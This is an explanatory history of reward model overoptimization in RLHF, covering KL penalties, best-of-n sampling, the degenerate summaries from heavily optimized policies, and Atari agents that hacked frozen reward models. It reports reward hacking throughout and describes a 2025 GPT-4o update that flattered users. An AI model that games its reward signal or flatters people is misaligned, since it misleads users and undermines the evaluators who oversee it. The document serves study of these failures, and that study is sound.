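# How early observations of reward model overoptimization led to quantitative scaling studies

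## Reward models, optimization and what it means to overoptimize

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that arises when developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human choices to predict which responses people will prefer. At first, people like the language model's responses better. If training goes on long enough, the predicted score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses falls.

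Researchers observed this effect several times between 2019 and 2022, usually while studying something else. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) covered it in one paragraph and a graph in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a long paper about summarizing Reddit posts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described a question-answering system that browses the web in *WebGPT*, and mentioned the effect in half a sentence to explain a safeguard in their training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called the effect "frequently observed, but not carefully measured" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured it by replacing the human judges with a large reward model and fitting short formulas to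 the resulting curves. Their set-up is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a variant with a 70-billion-parameter judge in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Reward model overoptimization went from a passing remark to a measured curve in about two years. Stiennon and colleagues had raised the practical problem early, writing that it was unclear how much one could optimize against a reward model before its evaluations became useless. Deciding when to stop a training run, or whether a larger reward model would be worth its cost, requires knowing where that limit lies. Measuring it takes a scale for the amount of optimization, a score for true quality, and a great many judgments, because the differences along the curve are small. Human judgments were expensive, and the training data for the summarization work alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

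### From comparisons to a policy

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with comparisons in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four responses at a time to get more data from each reading of the prompt; Stiennon and colleagues used pairs. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried a form of numerical rating, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests.

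The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model. Researchers take a language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next token of text, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number that the model assigns to response y, given prompt x. For a comparison in which the labeler chose response A over response B, training minimizes the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

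averaged over all the comparisons. The function σ converts a difference between two scores into a probability. If A scores one point above B, the reward model in effect predicts that a labeler will choose A with probability σ(1), about 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeler did choose A, and 1.31 if the labeler chose B.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to every response's score would leave it unchanged, so researchers have to choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Gao and colleagues set it so that the starting model's responses averaged zero before optimization, which is why their curves begin at the origin.

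The last step trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses. In the InstructGPT setting, which Gao and colleagues reused, the policy starts as a GPT-3 model already trained on human demonstrations. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because no human takes part in this loop, it is cheap to run for a long time, but the scores can stop tracking quality without anyone noticing.

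Most of the early systems did not train on the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β_KL · log[ π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, and π_init(y|x) is the probability that the initial policy gave it. If training has made a response eight times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1, so with a coefficient β_KL of 0.1 the response loses 0.21 points of reward. The reward model has to score the response at least that much higher for the change to be worthwhile.

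Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring when it might otherwise collapse onto one kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues, who had used the same formula a year earlier, also relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic in some tasks where labelers judged only style. Both Nakano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues said they used it to mitigate overoptimization. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in every experiment except those that examined the penalty itself.

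The early papers write the penalty coefficient as β. Gao and colleagues also use β, but for an unrelated coefficient in their fitted curves that governs how strongly true quality falls off at high optimization. An engineer chooses the penalty coefficient before training, while the other coefficient comes from fitting a curve afterwards. The subscript in β_KL marks the penalty coefficient.

### Two ways to optimize, and a measure of how much

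Reinforcement learning is one way to push responses towards high scores. All of the OpenAI work used the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm for this. PPO samples responses from the current policy, then raises the probability of those that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, while keeping the updated policy close to the previous one. It can repeat this process many thousands of times, starting each time from the updated policy.

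The other way to optimize against a reward model, best-of-n sampling, does not train the policy. Also known as rejection sampling or reranking, it draws n responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues used values of n of 4, 16 and 64. This method moves computation from training to use, since each answer a user sees requires generating n responses. It is also more conservative than PPO in one respect, because it can only return a response that the initial policy would produce within n attempts. PPO can change the policy through many small updates until it writes text that the initial policy would almost never have produced.

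Researchers measure how much optimization either method has applied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy to the optimized one. To calculate it, they divide the probability of each response under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial policy, take the logarithm, and average over responses written by the optimized policy. The penalty above uses the same logarithm, so on average it lowers the reward by β_KL times the KL divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

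OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a case in which the KL divergence can be worked out by hand. Suppose that the initial policy's responses to a prompt fall into eight equally likely kinds, and that someone keeps drawing until a response of one particular kind turns up. Every response that can still occur is now eight times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. Keeping half of the responses would give 0.7 nats. Keeping one response in 22,000 would give ten nats, which is roughly how far OpenAI had typically been able to go with reinforcement learning before true quality began to decline.

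KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether its responses got better or worse. Keeping the worst eighth of the responses gives exactly as many nats as keeping the best eighth. People often speak of "KL distance", but Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of his course on RLHF that the phrase is colloquial. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies generally changes its value. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of the KL divergence, which they called d. In the example with eight kinds of response, d is about 1.4.

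### What counts as overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. The gold reward is the score on an independent standard of quality, in experiments that have one to treat as the truth. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy so far that the true objective gets worse. Aouad and colleagues define it similarly, as a regime in which more proxy reward brings strictly less true reward.

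Overoptimization is a narrower idea than disagreement between the proxy and gold rewards. Suppose the proxy reward climbs from 0 to 1 to 2 during training while the gold reward goes from 0 to 0.6 to 0.4. After the first stretch, the proxy already overstates the improvement by 0.4, but the responses have become better, so it was right to continue. Further training does harm only in the second stretch, when the gold reward falls. The literature does not always keep these ideas separate. Gao and colleagues sometimes measure overoptimization by the size of the gap between proxy and gold, and sometimes by the point at which the gold reward peaks. They also show that if the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring responses would partly mean choosing responses whose noise happened to be high. The gold reward would then lag behind the proxy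 but never turn down. A gap on its own is therefore weak evidence that training has gone on too long.

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimizing a reward model is an instance of this law, with the proxy reward as the measure.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, and early papers added to the confusion. In the caption to their graph of overoptimization, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that optimization against the reward model eventually "overfits". The word usually means that a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. Reward models can overfit in this sense too. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit, because comparisons from the same labeling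 task were so closely correlated. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after one pass to avoid overfitting to a small amount of human data. Researchers can detect this kind of overfitting by holding back some comparisons and checking how well the reward model predicts them.

A reward model can pass that test and still lead to overoptimization. The held-out comparisons come from much the same sources as the training comparisons, but a heavily optimized policy writes responses unlike those in either set. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overfitting, where performance on the same task differs between two datasets, from over-optimization, where the policy really does improve at its objective but the objective was never quite the right one. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert goes further and describes over-optimization as a problem of measurement, not generalization.

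Overoptimization does not seem cleanly separate from overfitting. Stiennon and colleagues attributed it to their reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of summaries it had learned from, and a model that misjudges text unlike its training data is showing an ordinary failure to generalize. Lambert also lists overfitting in the reward model among the causes. The two still differ in how they are detected, because held-out comparisons can reveal overfitting before any policy exists, while finding overoptimization requires training the policy and judging its outputs by a standard other than the proxy.

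### Two gaps between the score and what people want

Two gaps separate a reward model's score from what people care about. The first is between the reward model and the labels that trained it, as when the model predicts that labelers would prefer a response they would not. The second is between the labels and what people want, because labelers may be mistaken, hurried, or judging something other than what the researchers had in mind. Gao and colleagues mention an example of the second gap, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even a reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

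Early figures give a sense of the second gap, if we treat the researchers' own judgment as what was wanted. When Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four summaries, the labelers made the same choice as the researchers 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers much more closely. When choosing between two summaries, their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The percentages from the two projects aren't directly comparable, because choosing among four is harder than choosing between two, but in the later project the labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Agreement between people making quick judgments of short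 texts would still not reveal a mistake that both groups shared.

The second gap later appeared in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it within days. By Lambert's account of the company's review, the training had included a reward signal learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in trial comparisons preferred the new version, and only some expert testers thought it felt off. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would not have prevented this, because users gave flattering answers better ratings.

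The 2022 measurements cover only the first gap. They replace human judges with a large reward model whose scores are correct by definition, so the labels cannot be wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and OpenAI's post sets the same issue aside in its opening paragraphs. Using real human judges does not automatically close the second gap. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same group of labelers whose choices had trained it. A good result shows that the policy has learned to satisfy those labelers, and training rewards it for exploiting their quirks.

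## What human judges saw as optimization increased, 2019 to 2022

In the first of these projects, labelers and researchers disagreed about what made a good summary before anyone had seen the labelers' own opinion of the summaries decline. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They collected 60,000 human labels for each dataset. To evaluate the trained policy, they asked three labelers to choose between its summary and a rival summary for each of 1,024 texts, and took the majority choice.

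The policy beat the human-written reference summaries on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. This worried the researchers more than it pleased them, because the policy was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Its copying was somewhat selective. On news articles it opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when those words were a teaser such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit it almost never copied an opening "hi" or "hello".

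Training could easily have reinforced copying, because the researchers instructed labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, and a sentence copied from an article is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model, the source supported 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries. For a model trained only on the reference summaries, which paraphrased more, the counts were 8 and 19.

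Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries because they mainly checked for copying, which is quick and could let them get through more work. The agreement rates fit this suspicion. In the paper's appendix table, labelers on TL;DR agreed with each other 46% of the time and with a researcher 38% of the time, although the main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and labelers. On a task about the mood of a story, where copying was no help, labelers agreed more with researchers than with each other. The margins of error are as wide as five points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

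None of this is overoptimization, which would require the labelers' opinion of the policy's output to fall as its reward rose. Ziegler and colleagues used one penalty coefficient for each summarization dataset, so they had no series of policies optimized to different degrees in which labeler approval could peak. Labelers also preferred a rule that copies the first three sentences of the source, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news, which suggests the policy could still have improved by their standard. Further training might have pleased them more while taking the policy further from what the researchers intended.

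The reference summaries may be partly to blame. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely and still got a similar result on news articles. On a seven-point scale, the first three sentences of an article averaged 6.23 and the reference summary 5.54. Surprised, they reread a sample of 143 cases and looked closely at the 20 in which the labeler had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The references had probably begun as "highlights" on the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. They concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

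So part of the 84% on news probably reflects weak references. The 96% on Reddit is harder to explain that way. Ziegler's labelers chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the reference 97% of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly with their labelers on TL;DR. The later team had filtered the dataset for quality, so the comparison isn't exact, but a difference this large suggests that the earlier labelers were judging something different from the later ones.

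### Fresh labels, and how much of the benefit was noise

Ziegler and colleagues had foreseen a different problem, that a reward model trained only on the initial policy's text may misjudge text from a policy that has changed a lot since. To address this, they collected labels online, sampling summaries from the policy as it trained, sending them to labelers and retraining the reward model 19 times. For comparison, they also trained policies offline, using 60,000 labels that all came from the initial model's summaries.

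Collecting fresh labels during training made little or no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labelers split 50–50 on the first and 48–52 on the second. For summarization, they preferred the online policy 65% of the time on news and 64% on Reddit posts. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) This suggests that fresh labels keep a reward model useful for longer.

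The online policy also did better on ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, but the researchers warned that this gap was possibly "largely noise", since training runs varied considerably and repeating them with human labelers was expensive. In human comparisons on TL;DR, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. With 1,024 posts, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, too small to explain this result. Either doubling the labels made the policy worse, which is hard to believe, or two runs of much the same recipe can differ by ten points because of unintended variation in training. The 64% win for online collection may partly reflect such variation too.

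Online collection also made quality control difficult. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's choices had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, and freezing the reward model while the policy trained against it. Stiennon and colleagues did this, which let them see what happened when they optimized too hard against a fixed reward model.

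### Summaries that improved and then got worse

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize policies against rm3, an earlier version of their reward model. It had 1.3 billion parameters and, by the label counts in their appendix, was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They trained a range of policies against it, varying only the KL penalty coefficient, and labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

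Because the reference summaries have an average score of zero, the reward model's score for a policy corresponds to a predicted percentage of wins against them. Researchers can plot this prediction next to the percentage of comparisons in which labelers actually preferred the policy's summaries.

Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. As optimization increased further, their preference fell below the prediction, and the paper reports that the reward model eventually became "anti-correlated with human preferences". At that point, raising the score produced summaries that people liked less, whereas optimizing against a random scorer would have brought neither gain nor loss on average.

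The appendix lists three policies trained against rm3, the KL divergence each reached, and how many times labelers compared each with a reference summary.

| Penalty coefficient | KL divergence from the initial policy | Comparisons with references |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats | 981 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats | 215 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats | 208 |

Halving the coefficient took the policy five times as far from its starting point, so the coefficient is a poor guide to how much optimization has occurred. The comparison counts come from a list of the data used to train the next reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues do not say whether the same comparisons are behind their graph. If the graph is based on similar numbers of comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the first policy and 3.5 for the other two, which is precise enough to establish a large rise or a collapse in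 quality but not whether quality peaked nearer to 9 nats or to 19.

Stiennon and colleagues let their main policies move fairly far from the starting point. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05 against a later reward model, and the 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended 18 nats away and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy 14 nats away. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and the larger policy's about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. These results don't establish that either policy had stopped short of its peak, since a policy can pass its best point and still beat the references.

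### What the reward model had come to favor

The most heavily optimized policy the paper describes reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the initial policy. The target length for summaries was under 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so this is more than five nats per token. On average, the trained policy made each token it wrote roughly 180 times as likely as the initial policy would have. Best-of-n sampling could never get near this point, because the number of draws it would need has more than a hundred digits.

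Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from this policy beside the human-written ones. One person wrote that a fridge broke a month ago and the landlord still hadn't fixed it. The policy's version begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight summaries follow the same template. Each begins with someone behaving badly, usually "stubbornly", followed by three question marks. A list of the things this is "negatively effecting" comes next, and the summary ends with a plea for help that includes the word "pls". The misspellings recur across the summaries. The researchers noted that the summaries were long and poor but still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

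The policy still wrote about the fridge and the landlord, rather than producing random characters that happened to score well. It had exaggerated features associated with good summaries of Reddit posts: stating the conflict, listing the consequences and ending on the question the writer wants answered. About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships or relationship advice, so many good summaries do end by asking for help. The eight samples also show the policy collapsing onto a single kind of response, which the KL penalty is supposed to discourage.

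Tests of the later reward models point to the same features. In one, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake about a quarter of the time. The larger model did worse when comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

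The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored it higher 89% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 66% of the time. A bias of this size does little harm when the policy's summaries vary in length only by chance, but a policy trained on the score for a million episodes, as these were, has ample opportunity to learn to exploit it.

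These tests came after rm3, so they can't prove what went wrong in the policy at 250 nats, but they show that some of the errors were specific and possible to find in advance. Someone who had tried the question test on rm3 might have guessed how the policy's summaries would end.

To address the problem, the team collected more labels. According to the counts in the appendix, the next reward model was trained on about 17,600 more comparisons than rm3. Nearly half of the added comparisons were between two summaries from the same optimized policy, either the one at 9.4 nats or the one at 19 nats, so the new reward model learned from the kind of text that heavy optimization produces. This applied the idea behind Ziegler's online collection in batches. The paper does not plot the same kind of curve for the new reward model, so it is unknown how far the extra labels moved the peak.

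### A fixed formula peaks earlier than a learned model

Overoptimization also happens with scores that are not learned from people. Stiennon and colleagues cited as a precedent the 2017 summarization work of Paulus, Xiong and Socher, in which reinforcement learning against ROUGE did not reliably produce better summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had already quoted that paper's conclusion that such training "can be detrimental to the model quality". Stiennon and colleagues also cited a 2019 robotics project by Cabi and colleagues, in which a learned reward function had behaved similarly.

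Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to compare ROUGE with their reward models. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter starting model and had people judge the summaries that each metric scored highest. The comparison is fair because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE and a reward model score on unrelated scales. Under reinforcement learning, the researchers would have had to decide how many ROUGE points equaled one point of reward.

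When outputs were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with any of the three reward models tested, and it fell faster once n became too large. This favored using human feedback. However, even choosing the best of 2,048 samples amounts to only about 6.6 nats of KL divergence, well short of the 19 nats that one of the rm3 policies reached.

Agreement rates partly explain this. When both summaries came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without human feedback, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one labelers preferred 58% of the time. When both came from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback, the rate was 50%, no better than chance. ROUGE is also largely insensitive to sentence order, so it can give a jumbled summary nearly the same score as a coherent one. A metric like this can separate bad summaries from passable ones but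 can't tell which passable summaries are better.

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 71% on the first set of pairs to 62% on the second. Labelers agreed with each other less on the second set too, 60% of the time against 69% on the first. Two summaries from a good policy are often about equally good, which makes it harder for anyone to choose between them. The drop in the reward model's accuracy therefore can't be taken as a measure of overoptimization. Harder pairs don't explain ROUGE's drop as well, because labelers still agreed with each other more often than chance on the second set, while ROUGE's agreement with them was no better than chance.

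Stiennon and colleagues also found that, at a given average reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the initial policy in KL divergence. They mention this in an appendix without showing the data.

### Better reward models, measured before anyone optimizes

Bigger reward models and more comparisons both looked likely to help. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. On these averages, the full increase in size, a little over six doublings, raised accuracy by roughly 11%, and the three doublings of data raised it by roughly 3%. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the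 accuracy of a single human labeler.

A year later, Nakano and colleagues found the reverse for question answering. For WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by only about 0.4%. Their trend for size was noisy, and their models were much larger, up to 175 billion parameters, so adding parameters may have already begun to help less. Either way, a developer with the budget for one more doubling could not have determined from these two papers whether to double the comparisons or the parameters.

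Neither set of figures measures the peak, so they don't show whether an extra 1.8% of accuracy lets a policy be optimized twice as far before quality falls or makes no difference to where it falls. Testing this with human judges would have required repeating the rm3 experiment with reward models of several sizes.

### WebGPT stopped before the fall

Nakano and colleagues optimized WebGPT against the same reward model using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, then asked labelers to compare the answers with those from a model trained only to imitate human demonstrations (behavior cloning). At the largest model size, labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little benefit.

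The researchers suggested that overoptimization was part of the reason for this difference. Most of the reward model's training answers had come from behavior cloning and best-of-n policies, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. Other possible reasons they listed were that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites before choosing an answer, and that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. The baseline also mattered, since reinforcement learning had appeared to help much more before they tuned their behavior cloning model. The ten-point gap between 68% and 58% is consistent with overoptimization but could have arisen without it.

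With the largest model, labelers saw no decline as n increased to 64 in best-of-n sampling. This is not very surprising, because best-of-64 amounts to only 3.2 nats of KL divergence for any model, slightly less than the least optimized of the three rm3 policies. Human preference stayed close to the predictions of a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, though the researchers expected those predictions to become too high if n grew large enough.

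The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. The researchers wrote that their second reward model predicted human preference well when they were not using reinforcement learning, which implies that it did less well when they were. They also stopped reinforcement learning early, using the reward model score to choose the stopping point within a fixed KL divergence budget. For the largest model, they had people compare answers at a couple of different budgets. Its training ended at about 12 nats, while the smaller models stopped at 10.5 and 6.8 nats. Human judgment therefore helped decide where WebGPT's training ended, but the paper does not give the results of those comparisons, so it does not show whether labelers saw quality fall.

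Avoiding overoptimization was sensible when building a product, but teams that did so more carefully had less to report about it. Stiennon and colleagues produced the rm3 graph by deliberately training policies they did not want to use.

### The price of a human-judged curve

A rough calculation shows why no one measured the rest of the curve. Suppose labelers prefer one policy's answers to a reference 60% of the time, and a more heavily optimized policy's answers 55% of the time. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 800 comparisons per policy. WebGPT's labelers needed around ten minutes per comparison because they had to read two answers and check the claims against the references, so each point on the curve would take more than 130 hours of work.

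A curve with ten points would then need 8,000 comparisons and over 1,300 hours. Nakano and colleagues had about 5,500 comparisons set aside for all of their evaluation. If the drop were three percentage points instead of five, the number needed would almost triple. The most interesting part of the curve, near the peak, would take the most comparisons to measure because the curve is flattest there and the differences are small.

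These experiments required substantial compute as well as labeling. Stiennon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty coefficient, and at their larger size a single run of reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. They report no repeats of the rm3 runs, although Ziegler's 40% result on TL;DR had already suggested that results can differ considerably between runs. They did train 3 to 10 versions of each reward model with different random seeds, because the order of the data and the initial values of the last layer both affected the results, and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons. This was good practice for building a summarizer, but it doesn't show how much the peak would have moved with a different seed.

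It was also hard to isolate a cause from the existing comparisons. The best-of-n experiment on summaries included reward models of two sizes, as well as an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about three-quarters as much data as its successor, which also had better training settings and a cleaner dataset. In the main human evaluations of WebGPT, n rose from 4 to 16 to 64 while the policy and the reward model grew together from 760 million to 175 billion parameters. Those choices used computing power efficiently, but a better answer from the largest system could have come from the larger n, the better policy or the better reward model.

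By the end of 2021, developers could expect quality to fall if they optimized far enough against a reward model. To estimate where the decline would begin, they had one published set of human judgments, on Reddit summaries. Those judgments did not show whether a reward model ten times as large, or one trained on ten times as much data, would have delayed the decline.

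## Experiments with a known or simulated judge before the gold reward model

Human comparisons cost too much to trace a whole curve, but researchers didn't need them for some tasks. In a video game, a program can answer every comparison by checking which of two stretches of play earned more points. Researchers can hide the score from the system they are training, let it learn from the comparisons alone, and then use the score to check how well it did.

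In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli experimented with simulated human feedback, using hand-coded descriptions of the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to modern neural networks, using both people and a simulated judge.

### An oracle for games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. An agent here corresponds to the policy in a language model experiment. The judge compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A neural network learned from these choices to predict rewards, and the agent trained to maximize the predictions. The judge was a hired contractor in some runs and a "synthetic oracle" in others. The oracle was a program that chose whichever clip had earned more reward in the game or simulator and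 declared a tie if they had earned the same.

With 700 oracle labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the true reward at every step, on all eight robotics tasks. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it assigned positive values to behavior that usually comes before a reward. Atari games were harder. With 3,300 oracle labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders.

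The oracle was a fair substitute for people for estimating how many labels a task needs. On the robotics tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as the oracle's. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. People did better in a few cases because they rewarded things that the official score didn't. In the racing game Enduro, for example, they gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent learn to pass.

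A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used an oracle for most of their experiments on nine games. They pointed out that an agent trained on human labels can score poorly in a game for four reasons. The reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, the labelers may make mistakes, or the labelers may want something other than a high score. With an oracle, only the first two are possible.

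Their human labelers supplied examples of the other two. The researchers estimated that people mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons. These errors did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. In the same game, labelers marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

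In experiments with an oracle, researchers treat its labels as what people want, so any failure must come from the reward model or the agent. Gao and colleagues later made the same simplification for language models.

### What happened when the labels stopped

Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. In one test they collected comparisons only at the beginning, and the results were poor. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers thought the reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behavior had changed since the early clips. The oracle provided the labels in this test, so human error could not have been the cause.

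Ibarz and colleagues examined this more directly by freezing the reward model from their most successful run of each game and training a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

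For these three games, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward model's score (the proxy reward, in the terms used for language models) and the true game score (the gold reward) over the course of training. The proxy reward rose while the gold reward collapsed, because the agents had found behaviors that the reward model scored highly and the game did not. Researchers call this reward hacking. The plots showed overoptimization of a learned reward, measured with exact scores, two years before Stiennon and colleagues published their peak in human-judged quality.

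The paper's appendix attributes the loopholes to timing errors. The learned reward usually matched the true one well over long stretches of play, but less closely over a second or two. An agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment, for instance by repeating the moments around a real success without completing it. Comparisons also convey little about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when compared with one worth 11 as with one worth 100.

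The usual checks would not have given a clear warning. When Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true score on the play of agents that had trained alongside the reward model, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. A new agent explored differently and found situations where the two disagreed.

The researchers found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labeling continued during training, the judge could penalize a new exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Even then, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Both Atari papers concluded that feedback should continue throughout training.

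After Ziegler and colleagues had trouble with online labels, Stiennon and colleagues froze the reward model. This gave them cleaner labels, but the Atari agents had failed when their reward model was frozen.

The Atari results are better evidence that the failure happens than of when to expect it. The plots show one training run for each of the three games, against the number of steps the agent had taken, which doesn't measure how much its behavior had changed. The researchers also didn't repeat the frozen-model test with larger reward models or different numbers of labels.

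### When the known reward is wrong

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the simulated judge to language models in a preliminary test before their work with human labelers. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters continued book excerpts for 24 tokens. The judge was a classifier that the researchers had trained to distinguish positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones. Its score was the log odds that a text was positive, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance and a score of 2 means about 88%. Given several continuations, the judge always picked the one with the highest score.

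The researchers wanted to know how many choices a reward model would need to learn from. They trained some policies directly on the classifier's score and others on a reward model that had seen only the mock labeler's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policies trained on the reward model did nearly as well as those trained on the classifier's score. The researchers held the policy to a KL divergence of about 8 nats in these runs and repeated them with five random seeds, which would have been very expensive with human labelers.

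Knowing the reward also let them calculate the best result that any policy could achieve. For a given penalty coefficient β_KL, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_init(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β_KL ).

This formula raises the initial policy's probabilities for high-scoring continuations. Suppose the initial policy is equally likely to write either of two continuations, and one scores two points more than the other. With a coefficient of 1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With a coefficient of 0.5, the ratio is about 55.

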